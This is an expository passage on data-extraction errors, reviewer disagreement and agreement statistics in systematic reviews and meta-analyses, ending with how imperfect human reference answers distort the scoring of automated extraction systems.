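*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (2022) is the largest study of extraction errors. Xu, Yu and colleagues took 201 reviews of the harms of treatments, which contained 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 trial entries. An entry is one trial's data in one meta-analysis, consisting of the number of participants and the number of events in each group. They checked each entry against the trial's publications, its supplementary files, the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and drug company websites.

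Four people checked the numbers in the reviews against their sources. They recorded a data extraction error when the numbers did not match, unless the reviewers had reported getting the data from the trial's investigators. They found errors in 1,762 entries (17.0%), with at least one error in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews. Two of the checkers then rechecked the work of all four and found error rates between 0.5% and 5.4%.

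Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into five types:

| Type | Share of errors | Example | Can a checker show that it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 49.2% | 482 cases of heart failure entered instead of 68, because 482 people had withdrawn from treatment | Yes |
| Ambiguous | 29.9% | 9 and 17 cases of heart failure entered for a trial that reported only 14 cardiac events in total | Usually not |
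| Zero assumption | 12.5% | No severe infections entered in either group, although the trial did not report on them | Only that the zeros have no source |
| Misidentification | 6.5% | One trial entered twice because it had two publications | Yes, if the eligibility rule is clear |
| Mismatching | 1.9% | Groups of 55 and 53 people entered the wrong way round | Yes |

The ambiguous type is mostly not error in the sense used here. Xu and colleagues define it as data that they could not reproduce from any source, where the outcome was not clearly defined and the reviewers had not explained how they got the number. They add that nobody can know whether such a number is correct. Perhaps the reviewers added up several kinds of heart problem, which would be a judgement, or perhaps they misread a table. The checker can show only that the reviewers did not document what they did. That is a fault, because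 readers can't verify the number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

The entries in the table's example add up to 26 cases of heart failure, but the trial reported only 14 cardiac events of any kind. Unless the reviewers had another source, at least one of their numbers must be wrong. So some of the ambiguous errors are probably factual errors, and which errors get classed as ambiguous depends on how carefully someone checks them.

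Assuming that no harm occurred when a trial report doesn't mention one is similar. Zero may be a sensible guess, because reports often leave out harms that nobody suffered. But investigators may also fail to report a harm that did occur, or may never have looked for it. Entering zero without comment treats missing information as a finding that the treatment is safe. This is clearly a factual error if the review's rules allow only reported data, and an undocumented assumption if they don't address the point.

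Without the ambiguous errors, the error rate falls from 17.0% of trial entries to 11.9%, and without the zero assumptions as well, it falls to 9.8%. Even at the lowest rate, about one trial entry in ten was wrong in published, peer-reviewed work. However, the reviews all dealt with harms, which trials often define loosely and report badly, so reviews of other outcomes may have fewer errors.

### Why the published rates differ so much

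Published error rates for extraction range from about 2% to 85%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. In *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024) examined their own consultancy's internal checking records for eight reviews. Of 96,675 data points, 2.26% had an incorrect value, and another 8.23% were relevant data that the first extractor had missed. At least one error occurred in 59% of the papers. The consultancy's work could therefore look more or less accurate depending on which of these figures was reported.

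A rate per review is almost bound to be high, because one wrong number is enough for the whole review to count. If a proportion *p* of trial entries are wrong and errors fall at random, the chance that a meta-analysis of *n* trials has at least one is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With the 17% rate from Xu and colleagues, this gives 61% for a meta-analysis of five trials, the smallest they allowed, and about 90% for an average-sized one of 12 or 13. The same rate of mistakes would therefore make a large review look worse than a small one. The actual figure of 66.8% is well below 90%, partly because many meta-analyses are smaller than average and probably also because errors cluster in careless reviews.

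Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an error rate of about 30% for people extracting data alone. The study behind that figure counted "any small discrepancy from the reference standard" as an error, so a wrong page number would carry the same weight as a wrong number of deaths.

*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), the published account of the REPRISE replications, describes its 11% as consistent with the 17% found by Xu and colleagues. But the two rates measure different things. The 11% is the share of discrepancies that were the original reviewers' errors (3 of 27), while the 17% is a share of all trial entries. The nearest equivalent in REPRISE would be 3 errors among the 40 reports that both teams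 extracted, or 7.5%.

### One extractor or two

Cochrane requires two people to extract data independently. It takes less work for one person to extract the data and a second to check it, and there is little evidence on how much better full duplication is. In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) searched for studies of extraction errors and of ways to prevent them. They found six, only one of which compared these two methods.

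In that study, extraction by one person with a check by another produced more errors than independent extraction by two people, with a relative difference of 21.7%. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The study covered only 30 trials in six meta-analyses, and the pooled results were nearly the same with either method.

Mathes and colleagues made a mistake in reporting this result. In their text, they call the 21.7% a "risk difference", which would mean about 22 extra errors for every 100 items. Their table and the original study's abstract both give it as a relative difference, which would mean, for example, an error rate of 18% instead of 15%. This is a factual error because the source document proves the text wrong, and it occurred even though one reviewer extracted the data and a second verified them.

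A later randomised trial with 26 pairs of extractors found an even smaller benefit from independent extraction. The error rate was 16% when a second person checked the first one's work and 15% when two people worked independently. Independent work also took about an hour longer per article.

Cross-checking catches mistakes, but it can leave many behind. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 people extract data on harms from 20 trials, ten of drugs and ten of other treatments. Before cross-checking, 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others contained an error. Cross-checking lowered these rates to 45% and 40%, a reduction of about a third. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in a preprint with the same title that the participants were all postgraduate students, which may be one reason these rates are so much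 higher than those in published reviews.

Duplication also works best on numbers that people usually get right. Suppose two extractors each get a number wrong 5% of the time, independently of each other. Both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time, so comparing their answers exposes nearly every error. If the paper is so confusing that each is wrong 60% of the time, both will be wrong 36% of the time, and when they disagree it may not be obvious who is right.

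Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit from duplicate data extraction or checking in published reviews. The odds of an error were 0.9 times as high in reviews that reported either practice as in those that did not, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.5. This is weak evidence against duplication, because only one of the 201 reviews said that a single person had extracted the data. Most of the others in the comparison group did not report how many people had done it.

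Experience seems to prevent fewer extraction errors than one might expect. In one study that Mathes and colleagues found, beginners and veterans both got about a quarter of the extracted items wrong, though the beginners tended to be slower. Mathes and colleagues conclude that the evidence behind the established standards is weak, and suggest reserving full duplication for the data that the conclusions depend on, such as the primary outcomes. That seems reasonable, since misreading one number in a trial's results table can do much more harm than getting a minor detail wrong.

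### A standard error entered as a standard deviation

The clearest example of a serious mistake is confusing the standard deviation with the standard error of the mean, since either may appear after a ± sign in a table. The standard deviation measures how much individual patients differ. The standard error measures how precisely the trial has estimated their average, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. In *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson (2025) describe this confusion as one of the most common data entry errors.

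Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each arm, a mean difference of 2 points between the arms, and a standard deviation of 10 points in each. The standard error of each arm's mean is 10 ÷ √100 = 1. An extractor who enters 1 as the standard deviation has copied a number that appears in the paper, but it is one-tenth of the correct value.

What happens next depends on the analysis. If the trials used different scales, reviewers usually pool standardised effects, dividing each mean difference by its standard deviation. The trial's effect should be 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, which is small, but it becomes 2 ÷ 1 = 2.0, which is enormous. If the trials all used the same scale, reviewers can pool the mean differences directly. The mean difference is still 2, but its weight is wrong:

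weight = 1 ÷ (SD² ÷ 100 + SD² ÷ 100)

With the correct standard deviation (SD) of 10, the weight is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. With the wrong SD, it is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, which is 100 times as much. Suppose the review includes four other trials with the same size and SD, none of which found any difference. The next table shows the fixed-effect results.

| | Correct entry | Standard error entered by mistake |
|---|---|---|
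| Trial's share of the weight, mean differences | 20% | 96% |
| Pooled mean difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6) | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.2) |
| Pooled standardised effect (95% confidence interval) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) | 0.29 (0.16 to 0.41) |

In the analysis of mean differences, the other four trials now have very little weight, and the review reports a precise benefit that comes almost entirely from one trial. A random-effects model would reduce the error because it weights the trials more equally. With the DerSimonian and Laird method, the mistaken entry still gives a pooled difference of 0.9 (interval −0.4 to 2.1), about twice the correct estimate.

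Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius (2022), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, checked 20 of the most cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research and found that 45% had mistaken a standard error for a standard deviation at least once. The true figure could be higher, since five of the 20 couldn't be checked because they didn't report individual effects. In one case, athletes had improved their squat from 123 to 148 kilograms. The meta-analysts divided the gain by the standard error of 1.7 instead of the standard deviation of 7.7, and got a standardised effect of 14.1 instead of 3.1. An effect that large would have meant an average gain of about 110 kilograms in eight weeks.

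A number like that should make anyone suspicious, but most mix-ups are less obvious. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, rechecked a well-known meta-analysis on whether recreational football improves adults' aerobic fitness. Nine of the 16 effects comparing football with no exercise had been calculated using the standard error in place of the standard deviation, and only three of the nine were large enough to stand out. The original papers had all clearly labelled the number as a standard error, so these were factual errors rather than matters of judgement. Correcting them reduced the pooled effect from 1.46 to 0.54, which still favoured football over no exercise.

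The same meta-analysis had also found football better than running. Correcting the mix-ups reduced this effect from 0.68 to 0.29, which was still statistically significant. The effect lost significance, at 0.20, only after Sandercock also removed two trials that seemed to duplicate others. Sandercock's abstract gives the impression that correcting the mix-ups was enough to make the effect insignificant.

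Kanellopoulou and colleagues advise peer reviewers to look for standard deviations much larger or smaller than those of the other trials, and to recheck the trial with the most weight. Either check would catch the mistake in the invented example. Rechecking the trial with the most weight would be less useful for standardised effects, because the usual variance formula gives a trial somewhat less weight as its effect gets larger.

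### Which errors change a result

Most extraction errors do little to the pooled result. Xu and colleagues corrected the data in 288 meta-analyses that contained errors but no ambiguous ones, and ran them again. The pooled effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of them (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). Its direction changed in ten (3.5%), and its statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). Including the 275 meta-analyses with no errors lowers the share with changed significance to 3.4%.

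Older studies of extraction errors mostly found the same pattern. In a check of Cochrane reviews described by Mathes and colleagues, every data-handling error changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. Another study, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared reviews of hip replacement that included the same eight trials. Between 8% and 17% of the data were inaccurate, depending on the outcome and the review, but the pooled relative risks differed by at most 0.05.

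Standardised effects seem to be more vulnerable to extraction errors. One study that Mathes and colleagues include checked two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 meta-analyses of such effects. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the effect for at least one of the two trials was off by more than 0.1. The researchers then recalculated ten of the affected meta-analyses in full, and in seven the pooled effect was also off by more than 0.1, which is half the size of the true effect in the example above.

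Whether an error matters depends first on the trial's weight in the pooled estimate. Leaving out the tiny Lima trial moved the blanket review's estimate by only a minute, but leaving out Oslo would have raised it from 9 minutes to 22. A mistake in the average age of a trial's participants doesn't affect the pooled estimate, though it might mislead readers about whom the result applies to.

When events are rare, a small extraction error can change a result substantially. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people in each group, two deaths in the treated group and one in the control group. Entering one death instead of two lowers the relative risk from 2 to 1, and the apparent harm disappears. In a trial with 200 deaths in one group and 100 in the other, miscounting by one would barely change the relative risk.

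It also matters whether the errors push in the same direction. Typing errors can make a treatment look better or worse, so in a large meta-analysis they partly cancel out. In the study by Xu and colleagues, correcting the data made the effect smaller in 151 meta-analyses and larger in 137. Entering a standard error as a standard deviation always makes a trial's result look more precise than it is and exaggerates a standardised effect. Adding more trials with the same mistake doesn't cancel it out, as the football example shows. Assuming zero events also tends to push the estimate in one direction, towards no difference when the groups are of similar size.

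These findings leave out the 266 meta-analyses with ambiguous errors, nearly as many as the 288 that Xu and colleagues could test. Nobody could rerun the 266 with corrected data because the correct data could not be determined.

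## Judgements on which trained reviewers differ

Even if every factual error were corrected, reviewers of the same question would still differ on judgements, which are decisions that the study reports and written rules leave open. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from a factual error or a difference in judgement.

Suppose a trial measures depression on three scales at four times, giving 12 results. If the protocol asks only for "depressive symptoms", an extractor can copy any of them without making a factual error. A review of five such trials could then pool any of 12⁵, or 248,832, combinations of correctly copied results. An extractor who picks whichever result most favours the treatment introduces bias, but a checker who saw only one trial could not tell this from an ordinary judgement. If the protocol instead names one scale and one time, only one of the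 12 results is correct.

Suppose the eligibility criteria require "adults" and a trial admitted people aged 16 and over. Including the trial is a factual error if the protocol defines adults as people aged 18 or over and requires every participant to qualify. If the protocol doesn't define the word, or doesn't cover trials with a few younger participants, the reviewers have to judge. If the rule is clear but the trial report gives only the minimum age for entry, readers can't tell whether anyone under 18 took part. Writing to the investigators might resolve that, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement about who should count as an adult.

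"Adequate" follow-up is vaguer still. One reviewer may take it to mean that the trial lasted long enough, and another that few participants dropped out. Even if both look at dropouts, they may differ over how many are too many. If the team sets a limit of 20%, a reviewer who then accepts a trial with 25% has made a mistake. But no trial report can show that the limit should be 20% rather than 15%, so whoever sets it is making a judgement that each reviewer would otherwise have made.

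### Several eligible results in one report

Researchers call it multiplicity when one trial report contains several results that all satisfy the protocol. The report may include results for several scales, time points, and treatment or control groups. *Caveat emptor* adds that reviewers may also have to choose between analyses, which can leave out some participants or handle missing data in different ways, and between conflicting reports of the same trial.

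Tendal, Nüesch and colleagues, in *Multiplicity of data in trial reports and the reliability of meta-analyses*, measured how far such choices can move a pooled estimate. They took 19 meta-analyses of standardised effects from Cochrane reviews, with 83 trials in total, and extracted every result the protocols allowed. A computer then picked one eligible result at random from each trial, pooled these results, and repeated this 10,000 times for each meta-analysis. Of the 83 trials, 36% offered a choice of time point, 35% a choice of scale and 29% a choice of group.

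Eighteen of the 19 meta-analyses included at least one such trial. In these 18, the median difference between the smallest and largest pooled effects was 0.40 standard deviations (range 0.04 to 0.91). Each difference is between the extremes of 10,000 random draws, so two honest teams would usually get closer results. The simulation also gave every eligible result the same chance of being selected, whereas specialists may share a preference for certain scales. The published estimates showed no clear bias. Twelve of the 19 favoured the treatment more than the median simulated estimate did, which could easily happen by chance (*p* = 0.49).

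None of the 19 protocols named a preferred scale. Eight dealt with time points, but only one was specific enough to leave reviewers no choice. Some gaps are hard to foresee. For example, the protocol for a review of humidified air for croup specified outcomes in the week after treatment, but the trials had measured symptoms between 20 minutes and 12 hours afterwards.

Tendal, Higgins and colleagues tested how people make these choices in an earlier experiment, reported in *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales*. They gave five experienced methodologists and five PhD students the protocols and trial reports for ten of the same meta-analyses, which included 45 trials. Each person worked alone. Two people counted as agreeing if their effects and confidence intervals differed by less than 0.1. Pairs agreed on 53% of the trial results but only 31%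 of the pooled results. The methodologists agreed more often than the students on single trials (61% against 46%), but only slightly more often on pooled results (33% against 27%).

The median difference between two people's pooled estimates was 0.22. In 28% of pairs it was at least 0.50, about the effect of inhaled corticosteroids on asthma symptoms, which Tendal and colleagues say is generally regarded as substantial. The next table shows the reasons they recorded for the disagreements. Each reason counts once for every trial it affected, and some trials had several.

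| Reason for disagreement | Count |
|---|---|
| Different choices of group, time point, scale, calculation and so on | 45 |
| Someone left the trial out | 39 |
| Errors, such as misreading a number or the direction of an effect | 12 |

Errors make up only an eighth of the list. Fourteen exclusions were made because someone thought the trial failed the protocol's criteria. Nobody established who was right, so some of these may also have been mistakes. But many choices clearly had more than one acceptable answer. One protocol asked for "long term (more than 26 weeks)" results, and one of its two trials had two eligible time points while the other had three. Between them, the ten people used every one, and they gave sensible reasons: to match the other trial, to follow patients for as long as possible, or to lose the fewest to dropout.

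Another trial did not report any standard deviations. All five students left the trial out, while the five methodologists estimated five different values. One took a value from the paper that introduced the scale, another averaged the values from the other trials, and the other three calculated one from the reported statistics, each by a different method. The methodologists' effect estimates for this trial ranged from −1.82 to 0.34, although one of them had also used a different time point.

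The experiment had no consensus step, which would have caught some of the errors but probably done less about the choices.

### Running every defensible version

A team can run a multiverse analysis instead of picking one answer to each open question. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* describes this as listing every analytic choice the researchers could justify, running all the combinations and reporting all the results. An ordinary sensitivity analysis covers only a handful of alternatives.

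The blanket review has three open choices with two options each: the Oslo time point, whether to include Lima, and whether to use a fixed-effect or random-effects model. That makes eight versions. All eight favour the weighted blanket, by 5.6 to 11.9 minutes, but only the original version has a confidence interval that excludes zero. The direction of the result is therefore fairly stable, but its statistical significance depends on these choices.

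Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues (2019), in *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices*, did the same on a larger scale for nalmefene and naltrexone, two drugs that reduce drinking. No trial had compared them directly, so analysts had to infer the difference from how each performed against placebo. Two earlier meta-analyses had tried this. One, funded by nalmefene's maker, found nalmefene better. The other, by Palpacuer's team, found no significant difference.

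The new analysis involved 12 choices, such as whether to include unpublished trials, which measure of drinking to use, and whether to leave out trials shorter than 12 weeks. Ten choices had two options and two had three, which gives 2¹⁰ × 3² = 9,216 combinations. In the next table, negative effects favour the drug named first.

| Comparison | Effect, 1st to 99th percentile | Statistically significant results |
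|---|---|---|
| Nalmefene and naltrexone | −0.29 to 0.29 | 425 for nalmefene, 616 for naltrexone |
| Nalmefene and placebo | −0.25 to −0.06 | 6,208 for nalmefene, none for placebo |
| Naltrexone and placebo | −0.37 to 0.09 | None for placebo |

Someone who wanted to promote either drug could therefore have found hundreds of significant results to cite. But 89% of the comparisons between the drugs were not significant, and the median effect was −0.04, so the analysis as a whole suggests little difference. Some conclusions depended much less than others on the choices made in the analysis, since no combination of choices made nalmefene look worse than placebo. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* reports a similarly stable result, with a significant negative association in 135 of 192 versions and a significant positive one in none.

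The percentages depend on which choices the analysts list and how many options they give each one, so they are not probabilities. The 9,216 comparisons between the drugs used only 3,856 different sets of trials. Some combinations may be hard to defend, such as a fixed-effect model when the trials' results vary a lot. Palpacuer and colleagues reran the analysis without such combinations and got nearly the same range, from −0.28 to 0.30. They acknowledge that any list of choices is partly subjective, and that two versions of the analysis may answer different questions if their criteria differ enough.

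### Rating the risk of bias

If one of the choices in a multiverse analysis is to exclude biased trials, someone still has to rate each trial's risk of bias. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) tested how well people agree on those ratings. Four raters with substantial experience of systematic reviews independently applied RoB 2 to the main outcome of each of 70 randomly sampled trials. Their agreement on the overall rating, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.24.

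The raters agreed best on randomisation (kappa 0.45), perhaps because papers often describe it in a sentence that raters can find. They hardly agreed (0.04) on departures from the intended treatment in trials where the question was the effect of being assigned to that treatment. For that part of the tool, raters must work out whether departures arose because of the trial and whether they mattered, which a paper may hardly discuss. Minozzi and colleagues attribute the difficulties partly to the wording of the signalling questions and partly to the raters' limited knowledge of the trials' subjects.

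In a real review, two people discuss their ratings and agree on a final one. Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, tested whether such final ratings match between teams. They took 109 physiotherapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews, which had rated risk of bias as low, unclear or high using the predecessor of RoB 2. Pairs from an outside panel of six rated every trial again and settled their differences, without knowing Cochrane's ratings or the purpose of the study. Kappa between the panel's overall ratings and Cochrane's was 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.06), practically no better than chance. Kappa between panel members before discussion had been 0.55.

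| Overall rating | Cochrane reviewers | Outside panel |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 3 |
| Unclear | 33 | 74 |
| High | 66 | 31 |

Because their totals differed so much, the two groups could have agreed on at most 67 of the 108 trials with an overall rating, even if they had ranked the trials from best to worst in the same order. The largest disagreement was over 45 trials that Cochrane's reviewers rated high risk and the panel rated unclear. Both ratings are warnings, so the groups differed here over how severely to mark a trial down.

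The method also made agreement on the overall rating difficult. A high rating in any one domain made the whole trial high, so a dispute about a single domain could change the result. Twelve of the 17 Cochrane reviews had not clearly specified which outcome their ratings applied to, and the panel may have rated a different one. Agreement was reasonably good (kappa 0.62) on how investigators had generated the random sequence, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The figure of 0.02 therefore does little to show that reviewers can't read a trial report. It is strong evidence that one team's overall ratings poorly predict another's, which also makes those ratings an unreliable standard for testing software.

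### Rating the certainty of the evidence

GRADE ratings depend partly on risk of bias, so some of the same disagreement carries over to them. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had two people independently apply GRADE to the main outcomes of each of three reviews from their own centre. Kappa for overall certainty was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis and 0.18 in one of pain relief after hip fracture. In the third, on torn shoulder tendons, the raters agreed 58% of the time.

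The raters agreed most when they could base their judgement on a number. For consistency between trials they used I², which measures how much of the variation in results exceeds what chance would produce. They treated values above roughly 50% as inconsistent and below roughly 20% as consistent, and agreement (kappa) reached 0.84 and 0.79 in two of the reviews. For precision, kappa was about 0.2 in all three. Rating precision requires knowing how large an effect must be to change a clinical decision, and for many outcomes nobody has established that. The raters also disagreed about the lowest ratings, since some thought a single study was enough for "low" and reserved "very low" for no evidence at all.

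*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) is more favourable, reporting that trained people agreed with each other more when they used GRADE than when they rated the evidence intuitively, and that two raters can use it reliably. Agreement did not improve when the raters worked towards a consensus. The two studies are compatible, since a structured method can produce more agreement than intuition and still leave a good deal of disagreement.

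### Why agreement statistics can't be compared across studies

It is tempting to line up all these kappas and conclude, for instance, that RoB 2 at 0.16 is more reliable than its predecessor at 0.02. But kappa depends heavily on how often the raters use each category. Suppose two raters assess 100 trials as low or high risk. They could reach the same raw agreement in two very different ways:

| | Mostly low risk | Evenly divided |
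|---|---|---|
| Both rate low | 90 | 45 |
| Both rate high | 0 | 45 |
| Only the first rates high | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rates high | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the first column, each rater calls 95% of the trials low. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the trials, slightly more than the 90% on which they actually agreed. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. AC1, a statistic devised by Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, that estimate is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

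Both figures are calculated correctly, but they are useful for different questions. Raw agreement or AC1 is the better guide to how often a second opinion would match the first. Kappa matters when judging whether these raters can pick out the high-risk trials, because they flagged ten trials between them and never flagged the same one.

Hartling and colleagues found that, in the bronchiolitis review, one rater judged all the evidence to be direct and the other agreed 41% of the time. They reported this percentage instead of kappa because kappa is always zero when only one rater gives everything the same rating. If both raters give everything that same rating, agreement is perfect but kappa can't be calculated, because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

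A low kappa can also hide fairly high raw agreement. *Effectiveness of booster strategies to promote physical activity maintenance* reported an average kappa of only 0.35 for risk of bias, but the average agreement expected by chance was 0.57, which implies that the raters agreed roughly 72% of the time. Gwet's method does not always produce a high coefficient either. Kanukula et al. (2024) tested a tool for rating bias from missing evidence on 42 meta-analyses of nutrition research, and found high raw agreement on most items but substantial variation in Gwet's coefficients.

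The two risk-of-bias studies also used different trials. One measured agreement among four individuals and the other between two final ratings, and Armijo-Olivo's team used a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. A fair comparison of the two tools would need the same people to apply both to the same trials and publish the full table of ratings, so that readers could calculate any agreement statistic.

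### Training, written guidance and better wording

Comparisons within one team avoid some of these problems. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, followed four raters through a Cochrane review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, their kappa for the overall rating was −0.15. They then wrote instructions for answering each signalling question in that review. With these instructions, kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The practice round and writing the instructions took about 40 hours.

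Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the document and how much to practice. The figures before and after the rise to 0.42 also come from different trials. Still, the raters had been doing no better than chance, so agreeing on what the questions meant probably made some difference.

The outside panel in the physiotherapy study had prepared in a similar way, with ten practice trials, regular meetings and detailed rules. For example, the panel rated envelopes used to conceal the next patient's treatment as low risk only if they were numbered, opaque and sealed. The panel's internal kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.21 to 0.41 in earlier studies. *Effect of standardized training*, the protocol for a follow-up study by the same team, attributes the higher agreement to the rules and the training, and sets out a test of whether training really improves reliability.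 Training can make a team's members agree with each other, but the panel's preparation did nothing to bring its ratings closer to those of Cochrane's reviewers, who had not taken part in it.

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tried changing the questions. They worked with GRoLTS, a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items about how fully researchers report a type of study that groups people by how they change over time. Five language models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that human experts had already rated. The team then looked for the items on which the language models and the experts disagreed most.

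Some of these items were ambiguous. One asked whether a paper included "information about the distribution of the observed variables". The language models accepted basic descriptive statistics, while the experts wanted tests of the statistical assumptions, and the wording allows either. The revised item gives examples of such tests. Another item asked whether the paper reported the size of each group for every statistical analysis the researchers had tried. The language models often answered yes when the paper reported group sizes for only some analyses. This looks more like a factual error than an ambiguity, because the item already asked about every analysis, but the team still split the item into two simpler questions. Someone therefore has to check whether a disagreement between people and language models comes from a bad question or a bad answer.

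After the revision, kappa between the experts and each of the five language models rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73 on the same studies. Some of that gain probably came from dropping four items, including one on which the models had matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Removing such an item raises average agreement even if the models do no better on the other items. The team also carried the experts' old answers over to the new items instead of having them rate the studies again.

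Fleiss' kappa across all six raters rose from 0.41 to 0.60, but ten of the 15 pairs of raters consist of two language models, so the rise mostly reflects greater agreement among the models. Van der Kuil and colleagues suggest that clearer items may help human raters too, which is plausible, but their study did not measure agreement between people.

### Reporting a range or tightening the rules

Some researchers conclude from results like these that a single pooled estimate conveys too much certainty, and that a review should report a range when reviewers could reasonably choose different time points, scales and eligibility criteria. In the spinal fusion reviews, for example, surgeons have reason to want both the pooled result and the separate ones. Better planning can't remove all such choices because, as Tendal and colleagues point out, nobody can fully specify the extraction without knowing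 what the trials reported.

Reviewers sometimes also disagree about the substance of a field. *The fraternal birth-order effect as a statistical artefact* discusses a meta-analysis of whether having older brothers is linked to homosexuality in men. The meta-analysis excluded one of the largest samples on the grounds that same-sex marriage is an invalid measure of orientation, but it included studies that had measured penile responses to stimuli. Other researchers could reasonably do the opposite, and clearer wording would not resolve the disagreement.

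The reply is that most measured disagreement does not reflect principled differences. The protocol in Tendal's experiment did not define "long term", so ten people interpreted it in different ways. None of them held a principled view that it meant nine months. The same goes for whether a single study deserves "low" or "very low" in GRADE. When teams wrote down what the questions meant, agreement usually rose. If vague rules are the main cause, reporting a range would reward poor planning, because a vaguer protocol would produce a wider range and make it harder to show that the review is wrong.

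This reply is probably right about many of the choices of scale and time point, but rising agreement does not prove that the question had a correct answer all along. Reviewers would agree if they all adopted a 20% limit on dropouts, but they would also agree if they all adopted a 10% limit. A better test is to propose a written rule and see how the reviewers react. If they would accept any sensible rule, the question was only vague, and the team should choose a rule before anyone sees the results. If they argue about what the rule should be, the question is open, and readers should see the result under each proposed rule.

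None of these studies sorted disagreements in this way, so the claim that vagueness causes most of them remains a reasonable guess. Palpacuer and colleagues recommend that analysts include only realistic choices in a range, because one widened by versions that nobody would defend makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

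## Scoring a system against human reviewers who may be wrong

A system scored against human reviewers' answers can lose points for correct answers where the reviewers made a mistake, and gain points for repeating their mistakes. How much this matters depends on how often the reviewers are wrong and whether the system is wrong about the same items.

### What a score measures

Take decisions that have only two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a trial was randomised. The system and the human reference agree if both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to fail on an item the reference got wrong than on any other. Then:

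expected agreement = (system right × reference right) + (system wrong × reference wrong)

If the reference is right on 90% of items, a perfect system scores 90%, because it disagrees wherever the reference is wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. These scores understate the systems' accuracy but rank them correctly. Each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 of a point to the score. If the reference were right only half the time, all systems would score 50%, whatever their accuracy.

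Anyone who knew the reference's accuracy could work backwards:

system right = (agreement − reference wrong) ÷ (reference right − reference wrong)

If the reference is right 90% of the time, a score of 86% means that the system is right (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 95%, of the time. If the reference is right 95% of the time, the same score means that the system is right only 90% of the time. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, repeated a similar correction with many plausible values for the radiologists' accuracy. It discarded the values that implied a negative number of patients and reported how many remained. The analysts had to guess at the radiologists' accuracy partly because their dataset kept only the radiologists' agreed answers. The two separate readings would have shown how often the radiologists disagreed, which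 is a good reason for review teams to save both reviewers' original decisions.

An impossible result can also mean that the errors are not independent. A score of 93% against a reference that is 90% right would imply that the system is right 104% of the time. The more general formula for yes-or-no items is:

agreement = 100% − system's errors − reference's errors + 2 × shared errors

A shared error counts in both error totals but causes no disagreement, so the formula adds it back twice. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 items, 100 of which are wrong in the reference.

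| System | Items wrong | Errors shared with the reference | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 95% right, independent errors | 50 | 5 | 140 | 86% |
| 90% right, independent errors | 100 | 10 | 180 | 82% |
| 90% right, shares half the reference's errors | 100 | 50 | 100 | 90% |

The system in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one that is 95% right, but it scores four points higher and ties with the perfect system. A buyer who relied on the score would therefore choose it over the 95% system, which is more accurate.

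Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same problem. In a simulation reported in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference biased estimates of the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests fairly little. The bias was strong only when just one test's errors closely followed the reference's. So a ranking of systems is most misleading when only some of them have learned from the reviewers who produced the reference.

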